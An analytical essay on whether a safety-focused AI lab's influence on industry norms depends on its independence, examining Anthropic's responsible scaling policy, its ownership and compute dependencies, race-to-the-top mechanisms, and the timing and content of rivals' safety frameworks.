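# Does a safety-focused AI lab's influence on industry norms depend on staying independent?

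## What is a safety-focused lab, and what would make it independent?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people in the field call these companies and their models the frontier. One of them, Anthropic, says it exists to reduce the technology's risks, which makes it a safety-focused lab. The label refers only to a company's stated purpose, so it can apply whether or not the company's models are safer than its rivals'.

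Anthropic's founders wanted to lower the risk from other companies' models as well as their own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that one company's visible safety practices push its competitors to match them, an effect he calls a "race to the top". If he is right, a good part of Anthropic's value to the public lies in how it influences other companies. Would that influence survive if a larger company bought Anthropic? Has Anthropic's reliance on larger companies for money and computers already weakened it? Both questions are hard to answer without first separating the several things "independent" can mean.

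### The companies

In 2021, former OpenAI employees, including siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with US regulators before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

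Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, began in London in 2010 as a start-up called DeepMind. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its AI research groups in 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and has had Microsoft as its main partner since 2019. All three companies are useful to compare because people who worried about the dangers of advanced AI helped found each of them, but they ended up with very different owners.

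### What a responsible scaling policy is

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first responsible scaling policy (RSP), which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities in its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since published similar policies, generally called safety frameworks. Anthropic's policy began as a set of "if-then" commitments (Anthropic, 2026), under which the company must put certain protections around a model if it can do a certain dangerous thing.

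Biological weapons are the clearest example. Anthropic first sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Staff test new models for this ability. If a model falls well short of the threshold, Anthropic can release it with ordinary protections.

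A model that crosses the threshold needs more safeguards. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are smaller programs that check what users type and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. It lets only certain trusted customers get exemptions from these filters, and it pays outsiders who find ways around the filters. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters.

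Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in effect in spring 2025, the company could release a model past the threshold only after it had put in place the stronger safeguards it calls ASL-3, for "AI Safety Level 3", and had checked that the model did not need even stronger ones. Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

The rule was hard to apply in practice. By February 2026, Anthropic reported, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge that its staff could run. The company could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution.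 Someone still has to decide whether the condition in an if-then rule has been met. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

The policy is voluntary, so the company can also change the rule. The ninth version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. The ASL-3 protections against biological weapons are among the company's own plans, so the example still holds.

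Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. A buyer that took control of the board would gain both the models and the power to rewrite the policy. Nothing in a voluntary framework could stop the buyer from doing so, although it might lose staff and damage its reputation if it publicly retreated from the policy.

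### Who can own a lab

Full acquisition is the simplest arrangement. When Google bought DeepMind, it took over the lab's costs and gained final authority over its plans. For market purposes, DeepMind was no longer a separate company.

A larger company can get much the same result without buying the business. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection AI, a start-up with its own chatbot, along with most of its staff, and paid to license its models. Inflection continued as a smaller firm selling to businesses, but the team that had made it a contender now worked for Microsoft. Both hire-and-license deals and outright purchases are forms of absorption, in which a lab loses its separate existence. This is true even if the company survives legally, because what competitors would have noticed or copied has moved elsewhere.

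In a partnership, the lab remains a separate company while a larger one supplies money, computing power or distribution, often in return for a minority stake. OpenAI and Microsoft are the best-known case. Under an agreement announced in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. Microsoft also held rights to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, so it could compete with a company it partly owned and supplied.

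A lab can also sell shares to the public. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic created five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so public ownership does not mean that anyone with enough money can take over.

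These arrangements overlap. Anthropic is a listed company, and its partners Amazon and Google hold minority stakes in it. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens as a percentage some months before the listing. Amazon has also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. One large company can therefore have money in two competing labs, and an outsider can learn rather little from a lab's legal form about how freely it can act.

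### Four senses of independence

Independence can mean that a lab controls its own decisions, has secure access to money and computing power, can speak freely in public, or exists as a separate competitor. A lab can have any of these without the others, so it helps to consider them separately.

If an AI company rents all its computers from an investor, its founders can hold most of the votes and still not control most of its decisions, because those decisions depend on having computers. The investor cannot outvote the founders, but it can raise the rent, favour other customers when chips run short, or decline to renew the contract.

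Anthropic is some way towards that position. Its founders and the Trust between them control the election of the board, while its strategic partners hold mainly non-voting shares. But the company needs enormous amounts of computing power, and Amazon and Google both supply it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) uses the filing to put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion of cash on hand before the share sale. Anthropic has to pay most of that bill with money it has not yet earned or raised, and control over votes would not protect it if revenue or fundraising fell short.

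Mowshowitz also concluded that the founders, acting together with the employees, can overrule the Trust. If so, Anthropic could be independent of Amazon and Google and still have nobody able to stop its management from weakening a safeguard. Independence from a parent company and oversight by people with no financial interest are different protections, but people who defend Anthropic's structure tend to treat them as one.

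Google DeepMind has the opposite profile. Its parent has its own chips, data centres and profits, so the lab does not have to persuade outside investors to fund it every year. Its access to these resources depends on Google's continued interest in AI, which looks very secure at present. But the lab does not have the final say over its own decisions, and it does not compete as a company separate from Google.

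OpenAI shows that a lab can be a separate competitor without fully controlling what it does. Its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft said that OpenAI "can now" develop some products jointly with other companies and sell access to its models to US national security customers, whichever cloud they use. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The wording implies that earlier contracts had restricted all of this when OpenAI was already one of the world's most prominent AI companies. These restrictions were terms of a commercial deal and didn't require a shareholder vote.

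The two companies loosened those terms again in 2026. Under the amended agreement Microsoft announced, its licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can serve its products on any company's cloud, though Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and a major shareholder. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an outlet that covers the company, dates the change to April 27 and reports that OpenAI already had an arrangement to run services on Google's cloud. OpenAI had therefore reduced its dependence on Microsoft partly by doing business with other large companies, including a direct competitor.

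A supplier can also depend on a lab. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. A supplier with that much revenue at stake has good reason not to cut the lab off. Whether this gives the lab bargaining power depends on how easily each side could replace the other, which the revenue figure alone cannot show.

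Freedom to speak is the easiest of the four to lose without anyone noticing. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, but it may redact passages for several reasons, including contractual obligations to third parties. A business partner that owns no shares in Anthropic could therefore limit what the public learns about a model's dangers. Anthropic does promise to disclose that each redaction exists, which limits the damage somewhat.

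Selling shares brings a different kind of pressure. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's filing played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal business. This is one reader's judgment, and such filings are mostly cautious legal boilerplate, whichever company writes them. In November, the month of the listing, Amodei published an essay calling for laws that would, among other things, limit the speed of AI development. This suggests that investors have not silenced him, though the company may present itself differently to lawmakers and shareholders.

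### What counts as influence

A lab influences industry norms when it causes its competitors to do something they would have done later, or not at all, if the lab had not existed. Amodei uses the same comparison when he claims that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI relative to a world without the company.

This test is demanding, and the order of events is not enough to meet it. Anthropic, which is an interested party, credits its first scaling policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Even if the dates are right, a rival might already have been drafting its own framework, or governments might have been about to ask every developer for one. In either case, Anthropic would have gone first without causing the others to follow. Better evidence would be an account from inside a rival company of why it acted, or a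 practice so particular to Anthropic that nobody else was likely to have come up with it at the same time.

A lab can influence a competitor by leading it to adopt a safeguard sooner, even if the competitor would have adopted it eventually. If Anthropic showed that a safeguard was affordable and a competitor therefore adopted it a year earlier, users of several generations of models would have protection they would otherwise have lacked, because the field moves so quickly.

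What the competitor changed also matters. Publishing a document is a small change in behaviour if the company goes on building and releasing models exactly as before. Putting working filters in front of a model, or delaying its release, is a larger one. A lab can also influence norms through law, by persuading legislators to require something of everybody. Weakening norms counts as influence too, as it would if Anthropic relaxed one of its rules and its competitors relaxed theirs because of it.

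The claim that a safety-focused lab's influence depends on its independence therefore requires three things to be true. First, the influence has to be real, so competitors must have acted differently because of Anthropic, not merely after it. Second, the influence has to depend on independence, so that the same people with the same policy would move the industry less from inside Google or Amazon. Since independence has four senses, it also matters which of them produces the influence. Third, the independence has to be intact. If Anthropic kept its name, its votes and its stock listing but could no longer risk displeasing the companies that supply its computers, it might already have lost the kind of independence that gave it influence.

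## How is one lab supposed to raise its competitors' standards?

Amodei's November 2026 essay starts from the premise that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers build the technology. A careful developer can therefore make its own models safer, and Amodei argues that it can make other companies' models safer too. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its good practices attract staff, which gives rivals a reason to adopt similar practices, and customers and journalists sometimes add to the pressure. Its published analyses of AI's dangers help the public oversee the industry. Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand because they happen without anyone coordinating them, which leads people to underestimate them.

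In a race to the top, as he describes it, a lab shows that a responsible practice is possible, and ordinary competition then spreads it. He does not mean a rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

### How the argument developed

Anthropic's early approach included only part of this. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published that March, gave the company's motto as "show, don't tell". It talked mainly about publishing research that other people could use and said little about putting pressure on competitors. In July, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that the safety features of the Claude 2 model contributed to a "race to the top", and that Amodei hoped others would raise the bar further.

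Anthropic's scaling policy of September 2023 gave competitors something they could copy in full. A month later, co-founder Jared Kaplan said he hoped they would, according to City AM's *Anthropic founder calls for a ‘race to the top’ in AI safety*. The idea is now one of Anthropic's official values. Its company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, says it wants to set the industry's bar for safety and security and "drive others to do the same".

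Amodei gave his fullest case for being a separate company in a November 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. After roughly five years at OpenAI, he had concluded that arguing with someone else's vision of how to develop AI was unproductive. He thought it better to leave with people you trust, build a company that others want to join, and keep its place in the market. If that works, he said, competitors copy you, and this changes their behaviour far more than arguing with a boss would. On this view, a takeover would put Anthropic's leaders back in the position of having to argue with a boss.

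Amodei is a founder explaining why he was right to leave OpenAI, so his account deserves some caution. He also called the new company a "clean experiment", but it cannot quite be one. If the race to the top works, OpenAI becomes more like Anthropic, and comparing the two becomes less informative over time.

### Published techniques

The simplest way is through research. A lab invents a safety method, tests it on its own models and publishes the results. A rival's researchers then use the method without having to invent it themselves.

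Anthropic's main example is constitutional AI, in which developers write down the principles a model should follow. The model produces answers, an AI system judges them against the principles, and the developers use those judgments to train the model further. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that OpenAI's model spec, a public document about how its models should behave, had a lot in common with constitutional AI. He also said the method gives a company a competitive advantage. A rival will copy such a technique out of self-interest.

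Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a harder case because for years it had no commercial use. Anthropic funded the research and published it anyway. According to Amodei, other companies then started doing it, some because the work inspired them and some because they did not want to look less responsible.

This route requires a lab to have the freedom to speak publicly and enough money and computing power to study large models. In 2023 Anthropic argued that outside access to another developer's model was not enough for interpretability research. But the lab does not have to be a separate competitor. Some of Anthropic's researchers had found interpretable structures in image-recognition models before the company existed, and Amodei recalls that his group at OpenAI did a lot of interpretability work. The same people could publish the same papers from inside a larger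 company if it let them.

### Recruits

The most distinctive part of the argument concerns hiring. When a researcher with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few people have done this, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. The essay gives no names or counts to back this up. In the 2024 interview, he gave interpretability as an example, saying that recruits told other companies it had drawn them to Anthropic and that interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere.

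The mechanism is plausible because a company that keeps losing the people it wants has good reason to find out why. But the answers it gets may be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may cite Anthropic's favourite practices because they want to fit in there. The rival then overestimates how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good. I would add that the rival can check the answers against whom it actually loses.

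Recruitment also helps people already working at rival companies. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that when Anthropic published its scaling policy, people at other companies responded by pushing harder for something similar. An employee who wants a safeguard can point to a competitor that has it and is still in business.

This route depends on the lab being a separate competitor. If Google bought Anthropic, recruits could no longer turn down Google for Anthropic, which would end this pressure on Google, though OpenAI might still face some of it. The lab also needs control of its own decisions, or it could not promise recruits that the practice will last.

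### Customers and the press

Amodei claims only that a similar dynamic sometimes operates. For example, a business customer might see a protection in Claude and ask OpenAI for the same thing, or a reporter might ask why OpenAI lacks it. Customers can apply this pressure only if they could take their business to a separate competitor. Reporters need only a public example for comparison, which a lab inside a larger company could also provide.

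Customers may do little to raise safety standards. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex AI model, much as passengers cannot judge aviation software. Waiting to see which products fail is a bad plan if a failure might be catastrophic, and many of the victims would not be customers. A firm that buys a model to answer customer emails will complain when the answers are wrong, but it has much less commercial reason to ask how easily someone could use the model to help make a bioweapon.

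### Risk reports and laws

A lab that studies its own models' dangers can tell officials what to ask other developers. Before Amodei testified to senators in 2023, Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to test whether AI could help people misuse biology. He told the senators that current systems could supply some of the difficult steps, incompletely and unreliably, and that systems two or three years later might supply all of them. To advise officials this way, a lab needs access to powerful models and freedom to speak publicly. It could have an owner, as long as the owner did not mind the publicity.

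Good evidence is harder to produce than the theory assumes. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a capability threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act. By February 2026 it judged that this had mostly not happened, because ambiguous results like those of its biology tests made a weak case.

Once a company has tried a practice and found out what works, legislators can also require a version of it from every company. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, called scaling policies a "prototype" for regulation and not a substitute for it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had first suggested such policies, and Anthropic could add the experience of running one. Amodei reported spending 10 to 20 percent of his time on Anthropic's policy for three months, and several teams had to hire quickly to meet its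 requirements.

Anthropic now says that the principles behind these policies helped inform laws in California and New York and a European Union code of practice. However much credit Anthropic deserves, a lab needs two kinds of independence to influence laws this way. It needs control of its own decisions to try a practice, and freedom to speak publicly to recommend that practice to legislators.

### Why being at the frontier matters

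Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can pull the others up more strongly. He does not explain why, but the routes suggest some reasons. More researchers and customers want what the leader offers. Rivals also find it harder to dismiss a leader's safeguard as something only a company with little to lose would adopt. There is also a technical reason. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some safety methods work only on large models, and that some serious dangers may appear only in very capable ones.

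In a footnote, Amodei adds that a company that is not in the lead can still raise its competitors' standards, just less powerfully. A safety-focused lab could let others go first and give up little if its influence falls slowly as it drops behind, but if its influence falls steeply, it has to match its rivals' spending to keep it. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz cites the footnote in arguing that the benefits of leading don't justify the drawbacks, since a lab can influence others from second place and he thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate.

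The frontier claim also involves secure access to money and computing power, which the recruitment story omits. Anthropic needs to be separate from Google to compete with it for staff, but it also needs computing power from Google and others to attract them.

### A worked example

Suppose adopting a safeguard would set a rival back by 10 units, counting money, delay and lost sales together. Refusing it would also hurt the rival, which would lose recruits and customers and attract scrutiny. All the numbers in this example are invented.

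| | Independent lab | Absorbed lab, weaker pull on recruits | Absorbed lab, parent also reaches more customers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rival's loss of recruits | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Rival's loss of customers | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Scrutiny of rival | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total cost of refusing** | **12** | **9** | **13** |
| Cost of adopting | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rival's choice | Adopts | Refuses | Adopts |

While the lab is independent, the rival adopts its standard because it would lose more by refusing. If a parent company absorbs the lab, the recruitment effect falls from 5 to 2 and the rival refuses. But if the parent also sells the safer model to many more customers, the customer effect rises from 3 to 7 and the rival adopts the standard after all. Absorption can therefore weaken or strengthen a lab's influence, depending on which change is larger.

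In the middle case, absorption makes a difference only for safeguards that cost between 9 and 12. The rival would adopt a cheaper safeguard even if the lab were absorbed, and would refuse a more expensive one even if the lab stayed independent. The last column also holds only if the parent keeps the safeguard. If the parent drops it to save money, the rival no longer faces pressure to match it.

### When each company watches the others

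In the example, the rival faces only Anthropic. In practice, it also worries about falling behind a third company that skips the safeguard. Askell and colleagues analyse this as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. If they all cut corners, their competitive positions stay about the same and their products are more dangerous.

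Their model has two companies, each of which either develops responsibly or does not. Let *p* be the first company's estimate of the chance that the other will be responsible. The first company is responsible if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Here *a* is what a company gets if both companies are responsible, and *b* is what it gets if it alone is responsible. If it cuts corners, it gets *c* when the other company is responsible and *d* when neither is. A safety-focused lab can change several of these terms. Free safety techniques reduce what a company spends to be responsible alone, which raises *b*. Losing recruits over cutting corners lowers *c* and *d*. The lab can also raise *p* by being open about its own conduct.

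Trust can make up for lost recruits. In the middle case above, the pressure on the rival is only 9. Suppose that 4 of the safeguard's cost of 10 is ground lost to a third company that might not adopt it. If the third company does adopt, the cost falls to 6. If the rival thinks this will happen with probability *p*, its expected cost is 6 + 4 × (1 − *p*). That is below 9 whenever *p* is above one in four, so the rival can doubt that the third company will adopt and still have reason to adopt the safeguard itself.

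Trust can also decline, and Askell and colleagues warn that when one company visibly trusts another less, we should expect the other to trust it less in return. After Anthropic loosened its scaling policy in February 2026, a critic asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

### Where the mechanism fails

Competitors cannot copy a practice they cannot see, and researchers cannot choose an employer because of it. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and held it back. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei put the delay at roughly six months and said the company had not been sure it wanted to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and a race began anyway. Anthropic explained its decision in *Core views on AI safety* the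 following March, too late to influence that release. Amodei answers this sort of worry by saying that researchers are sophisticated and look at substance. That is probably true of practices they can ask friends about, but less so of closely guarded matters such as security. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to an employee's, could make more of these practices visible, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

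Other practices are too burdensome for recruits or customers to push a rival into adopting them. Anthropic found its ASL-3 safeguards manageable, but doubts that one company could implement the strongest protections it once had in mind. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A company that slows down alone may also lose its place at the frontier. Amodei wants a law to limit the pace of development, which suggests that he does not expect competition for staff to slow his rivals.

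The pressure also doesn't reach developers who hire and sell elsewhere. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of the leading American labs. A researcher who joins Anthropic in San Francisco has probably not turned down a job at DeepSeek, so DeepSeek hears no complaint. Amodei had already warned in his Senate testimony that, whatever responsible companies did, some people would build dangerous systems from scratch, steal them or adapt open models.

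Older industries have faced the same problem. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the US chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear operators inspect one another's plants and share good practice. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme more highly, probably partly because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties. The race to the top isn't backed by such a regulator, so on this comparison it looks more like the chemical programme.

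At a US government summit in November 2024, Amodei said that safety testing had to become mandatory, though he urged care in how this was done (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models*, 2024). He does not claim that voluntary pressure is enough. A testing law would also apply to American developers that have never lost a recruit or a customer to Anthropic.

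## Did other companies adopt safety frameworks because Anthropic did?

Safety frameworks are public, so outsiders can check who followed whom more easily than they can check most claims about influence. Eleven other companies have published one since Anthropic did in September 2023. Anthropic takes credit for the first two, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which it says followed within a few months.

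Anthropic was the first company to adopt a safety framework, but others, including some governments, were pushing the same companies to adopt one at the same time.

### The order of publication

| Date | New frameworks | Months after Anthropic's | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---:|---|
| July 2023 | None | – | White House obtains voluntary safety commitments from seven companies |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 0 | UK asks leading companies for their safety policies |
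| October 2023 | None | 1 | UK publishes the replies before its Bletchley summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 3 | – |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 8 | Companies sign commitments at the Seoul summit |
| Rest of 2024 | Naver, Magic | 9–15 | – |
| January–March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI | 16–18 | Seoul deadline falls at the Paris summit |

"Within a few months" is a fair description of when OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed Anthropic's framework, but it understates how long Google DeepMind took. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and four days before the Seoul summit opened. Meta took 17 months.

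Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more signed later. According to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company without a safety framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to explain when a severe risk would be intolerable and how the company would stay below that level. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the most extreme cases.

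Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before the Seoul summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. By March 2025, the number had reached twelve, according to the 2025 edition. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, so at least seven must have come out in the first three months of that year, around the deadline.

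The spread of safety frameworks then stopped, or nearly stopped. In March 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, still counted eleven adopters besides Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, examined nine leading companies and found that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no framework of their own. The index leaves out many smaller developers, so one of them may have published a framework since, but no newer count exceeds twelve, including Anthropic.

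All twelve companies that published safety frameworks signed the Seoul commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories did not publish one, including all three Chinese companies. The eight include IBM, which only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers on-device AI, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

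Many companies published frameworks around the deadline, and a long gap followed, which looks like companies keeping a promise to governments. If losing recruits and customers to Anthropic had been the main pressure, adoption would probably have been more gradual, and Meta would have felt that pressure well before 2025. For the seven companies that published in early 2025, the promise made in Seoul better explains the timing.

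### Who else was pushing

That leaves OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two companies Anthropic names. They had at least three other reasons to write a framework.

The idea of safety frameworks was already available when Anthropic tried it in September 2023. METR says it introduced the concept earlier that year, and Amodei has acknowledged the role of the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of. METR has also written example frameworks and offers to help companies with theirs, so two companies that took its advice could end up with similar documents without copying each other.

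Still, METR is a nonprofit that does not sell a frontier model, so companies could easily dismiss its proposal as impractical. Anthropic's example was harder to dismiss, which probably helped anyone at OpenAI who was already arguing for a framework.

Governments were the second source of pressure. On July 21, 2023, the White House secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*. The companies promised, among other things, to make sure products were safe before introducing them, which gave all seven a reason to explain how they tested their models. But the pledges explain the frameworks' form rather poorly, because promising to test a product is very different from naming a dangerous ability in advance and deciding what to do if a model has it.

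A request from the British government explains the other companies' frameworks much better than Anthropic's example does. In September 2023, the same month Anthropic published its policy, the UK's Technology Secretary asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) covers nine areas, and the first is "responsible capability scaling". That area includes most of what makes up a safety framework. The government wanted companies to decide in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and at what level of dangerous capability they would slow down or pause.

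The same seven companies replied, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have had to answer a question about scaling policies even if Anthropic had published nothing. *AI safety policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the companies' policies with the 42 practices the government recommended and concluded that the companies were falling short.

OpenAI had also started its own work by then. On October 26, 2023, it announced a Preparedness team, whose tasks included writing a "risk-informed development policy". The next day, the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* said that several companies were already putting capability scaling into action. Only Anthropic had published a framework then, so at least one other company must have been working on one in private.

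The publication dates don't show whether OpenAI started its safety framework before or after Anthropic published its own. Amodei spent three months working part-time on Anthropic's first policy, and OpenAI published three months after Anthropic. OpenAI could have started from scratch when Anthropic's policy came out in September and finished in time, or it could already have been well into a draft.

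Dubach (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *Two Anthropics*. He argues that OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have developed similar frameworks in parallel because they faced similar regulatory pressure, which makes the race-to-the-top claim hard to disprove. This is a blogger's opinion, but the sequence of events in 2023 supports it.

Even if these explanations are right, Anthropic may have had some influence. British officials may have found it easier to ask for scaling policies once a company had one. The Seoul commitments also resemble Anthropic's first policy quite closely, since both include thresholds, required safeguards and a promise to stop if the safeguards fall short. If officials used that policy as a model, Anthropic influenced Meta's framework through governments.

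Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Their claim is useful support from outside Anthropic, although they don't name the companies or explain how they know. Together with the dates, it suggests that Anthropic influenced what the frameworks contained more than whether companies wrote them. Anthropic may also have sped up OpenAI's framework by some months.

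### What the others borrowed

If Anthropic shaped the contents of other companies' frameworks, those frameworks should resemble its own. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), a comparison posted on an online forum, finds that the three leading companies' policies have a similar basic structure. The table compares the versions in force in late 2025, using extracts METR collected. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

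| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for a threshold | Capability Threshold | High or Critical capability | Critical Capability Level |
| Dangers covered | CBRN weapons, automated AI research, cyber operations (under assessment) | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons, cyber, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
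| Whom the lower weapons threshold concerns | People with a basic technical background | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| How safeguards rise | Numbered AI Safety Levels | Before release at High, during development too at Critical | Separate measures for each kind of danger |
| Conditions for halting release and development | Both | Both | Both |

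All three policies have the same if-then structure. OpenAI's lower threshold for weapons is particularly close to Anthropic's, though OpenAI also compares the model's help with what a novice could do using the tools available in 2021.

Google DeepMind sets its threshold differently, based on how much additional harm to expect if people with limited resources had the model, and doesn't mention their education. Its framework also covers harmful manipulation, which Anthropic's policy did not.

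We can't tell from the similarities who copied whom, because companies that consulted the same biosecurity specialists might easily have worried about the same kind of novice. Microsoft's threshold for high risk includes help for a "medium-skilled" person with a science education, which resembles Anthropic's threshold. But Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk, the scale OpenAI used in its first framework. Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner, so it may have learned at least as much from OpenAI as from Anthropic.

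Fewer companies adopted promises to halt development or release than adopted the other parts of a safety framework. By METR's December 2025 tally, all twelve frameworks included safeguards for released models, but nine had conditions for halting a release and only eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none for development. Several companies that made such promises, including Anthropic, have since weakened them.

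Some of the later safety frameworks have little in common with Anthropic's. Cohere, a Canadian start-up that sells models to businesses, focuses on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. It leaves out the risk of AI acting autonomously because it considers research on the subject immature. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia set no capability thresholds in METR's sense, although thresholds were the central idea of Anthropic's policy.

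No other company adopted Anthropic's numbered safety levels, but this hardly matters because a company can protect a model well with different labels. It matters more that hardly any copied Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) checked all twelve frameworks for an equivalent executive. Anthropic scored 75 percent. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role without much detail, and the median company scored zero.

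Rivals copied Anthropic's way of describing risk far more readily than its checks on management. Expense can't be the obstacle to appointing an officer of this kind, since the post costs very little compared with training a model. But the officer has a formal reason to object when the chief executive wants to release a model.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded each framework on 65 criteria, drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0 percent on a criterion if it ignores the subject, 50 percent if it covers it moderately well and 100 percent if it covers it almost as well as possible. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria and grouped them under four headings that count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating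 them and governing the process.

| Company | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

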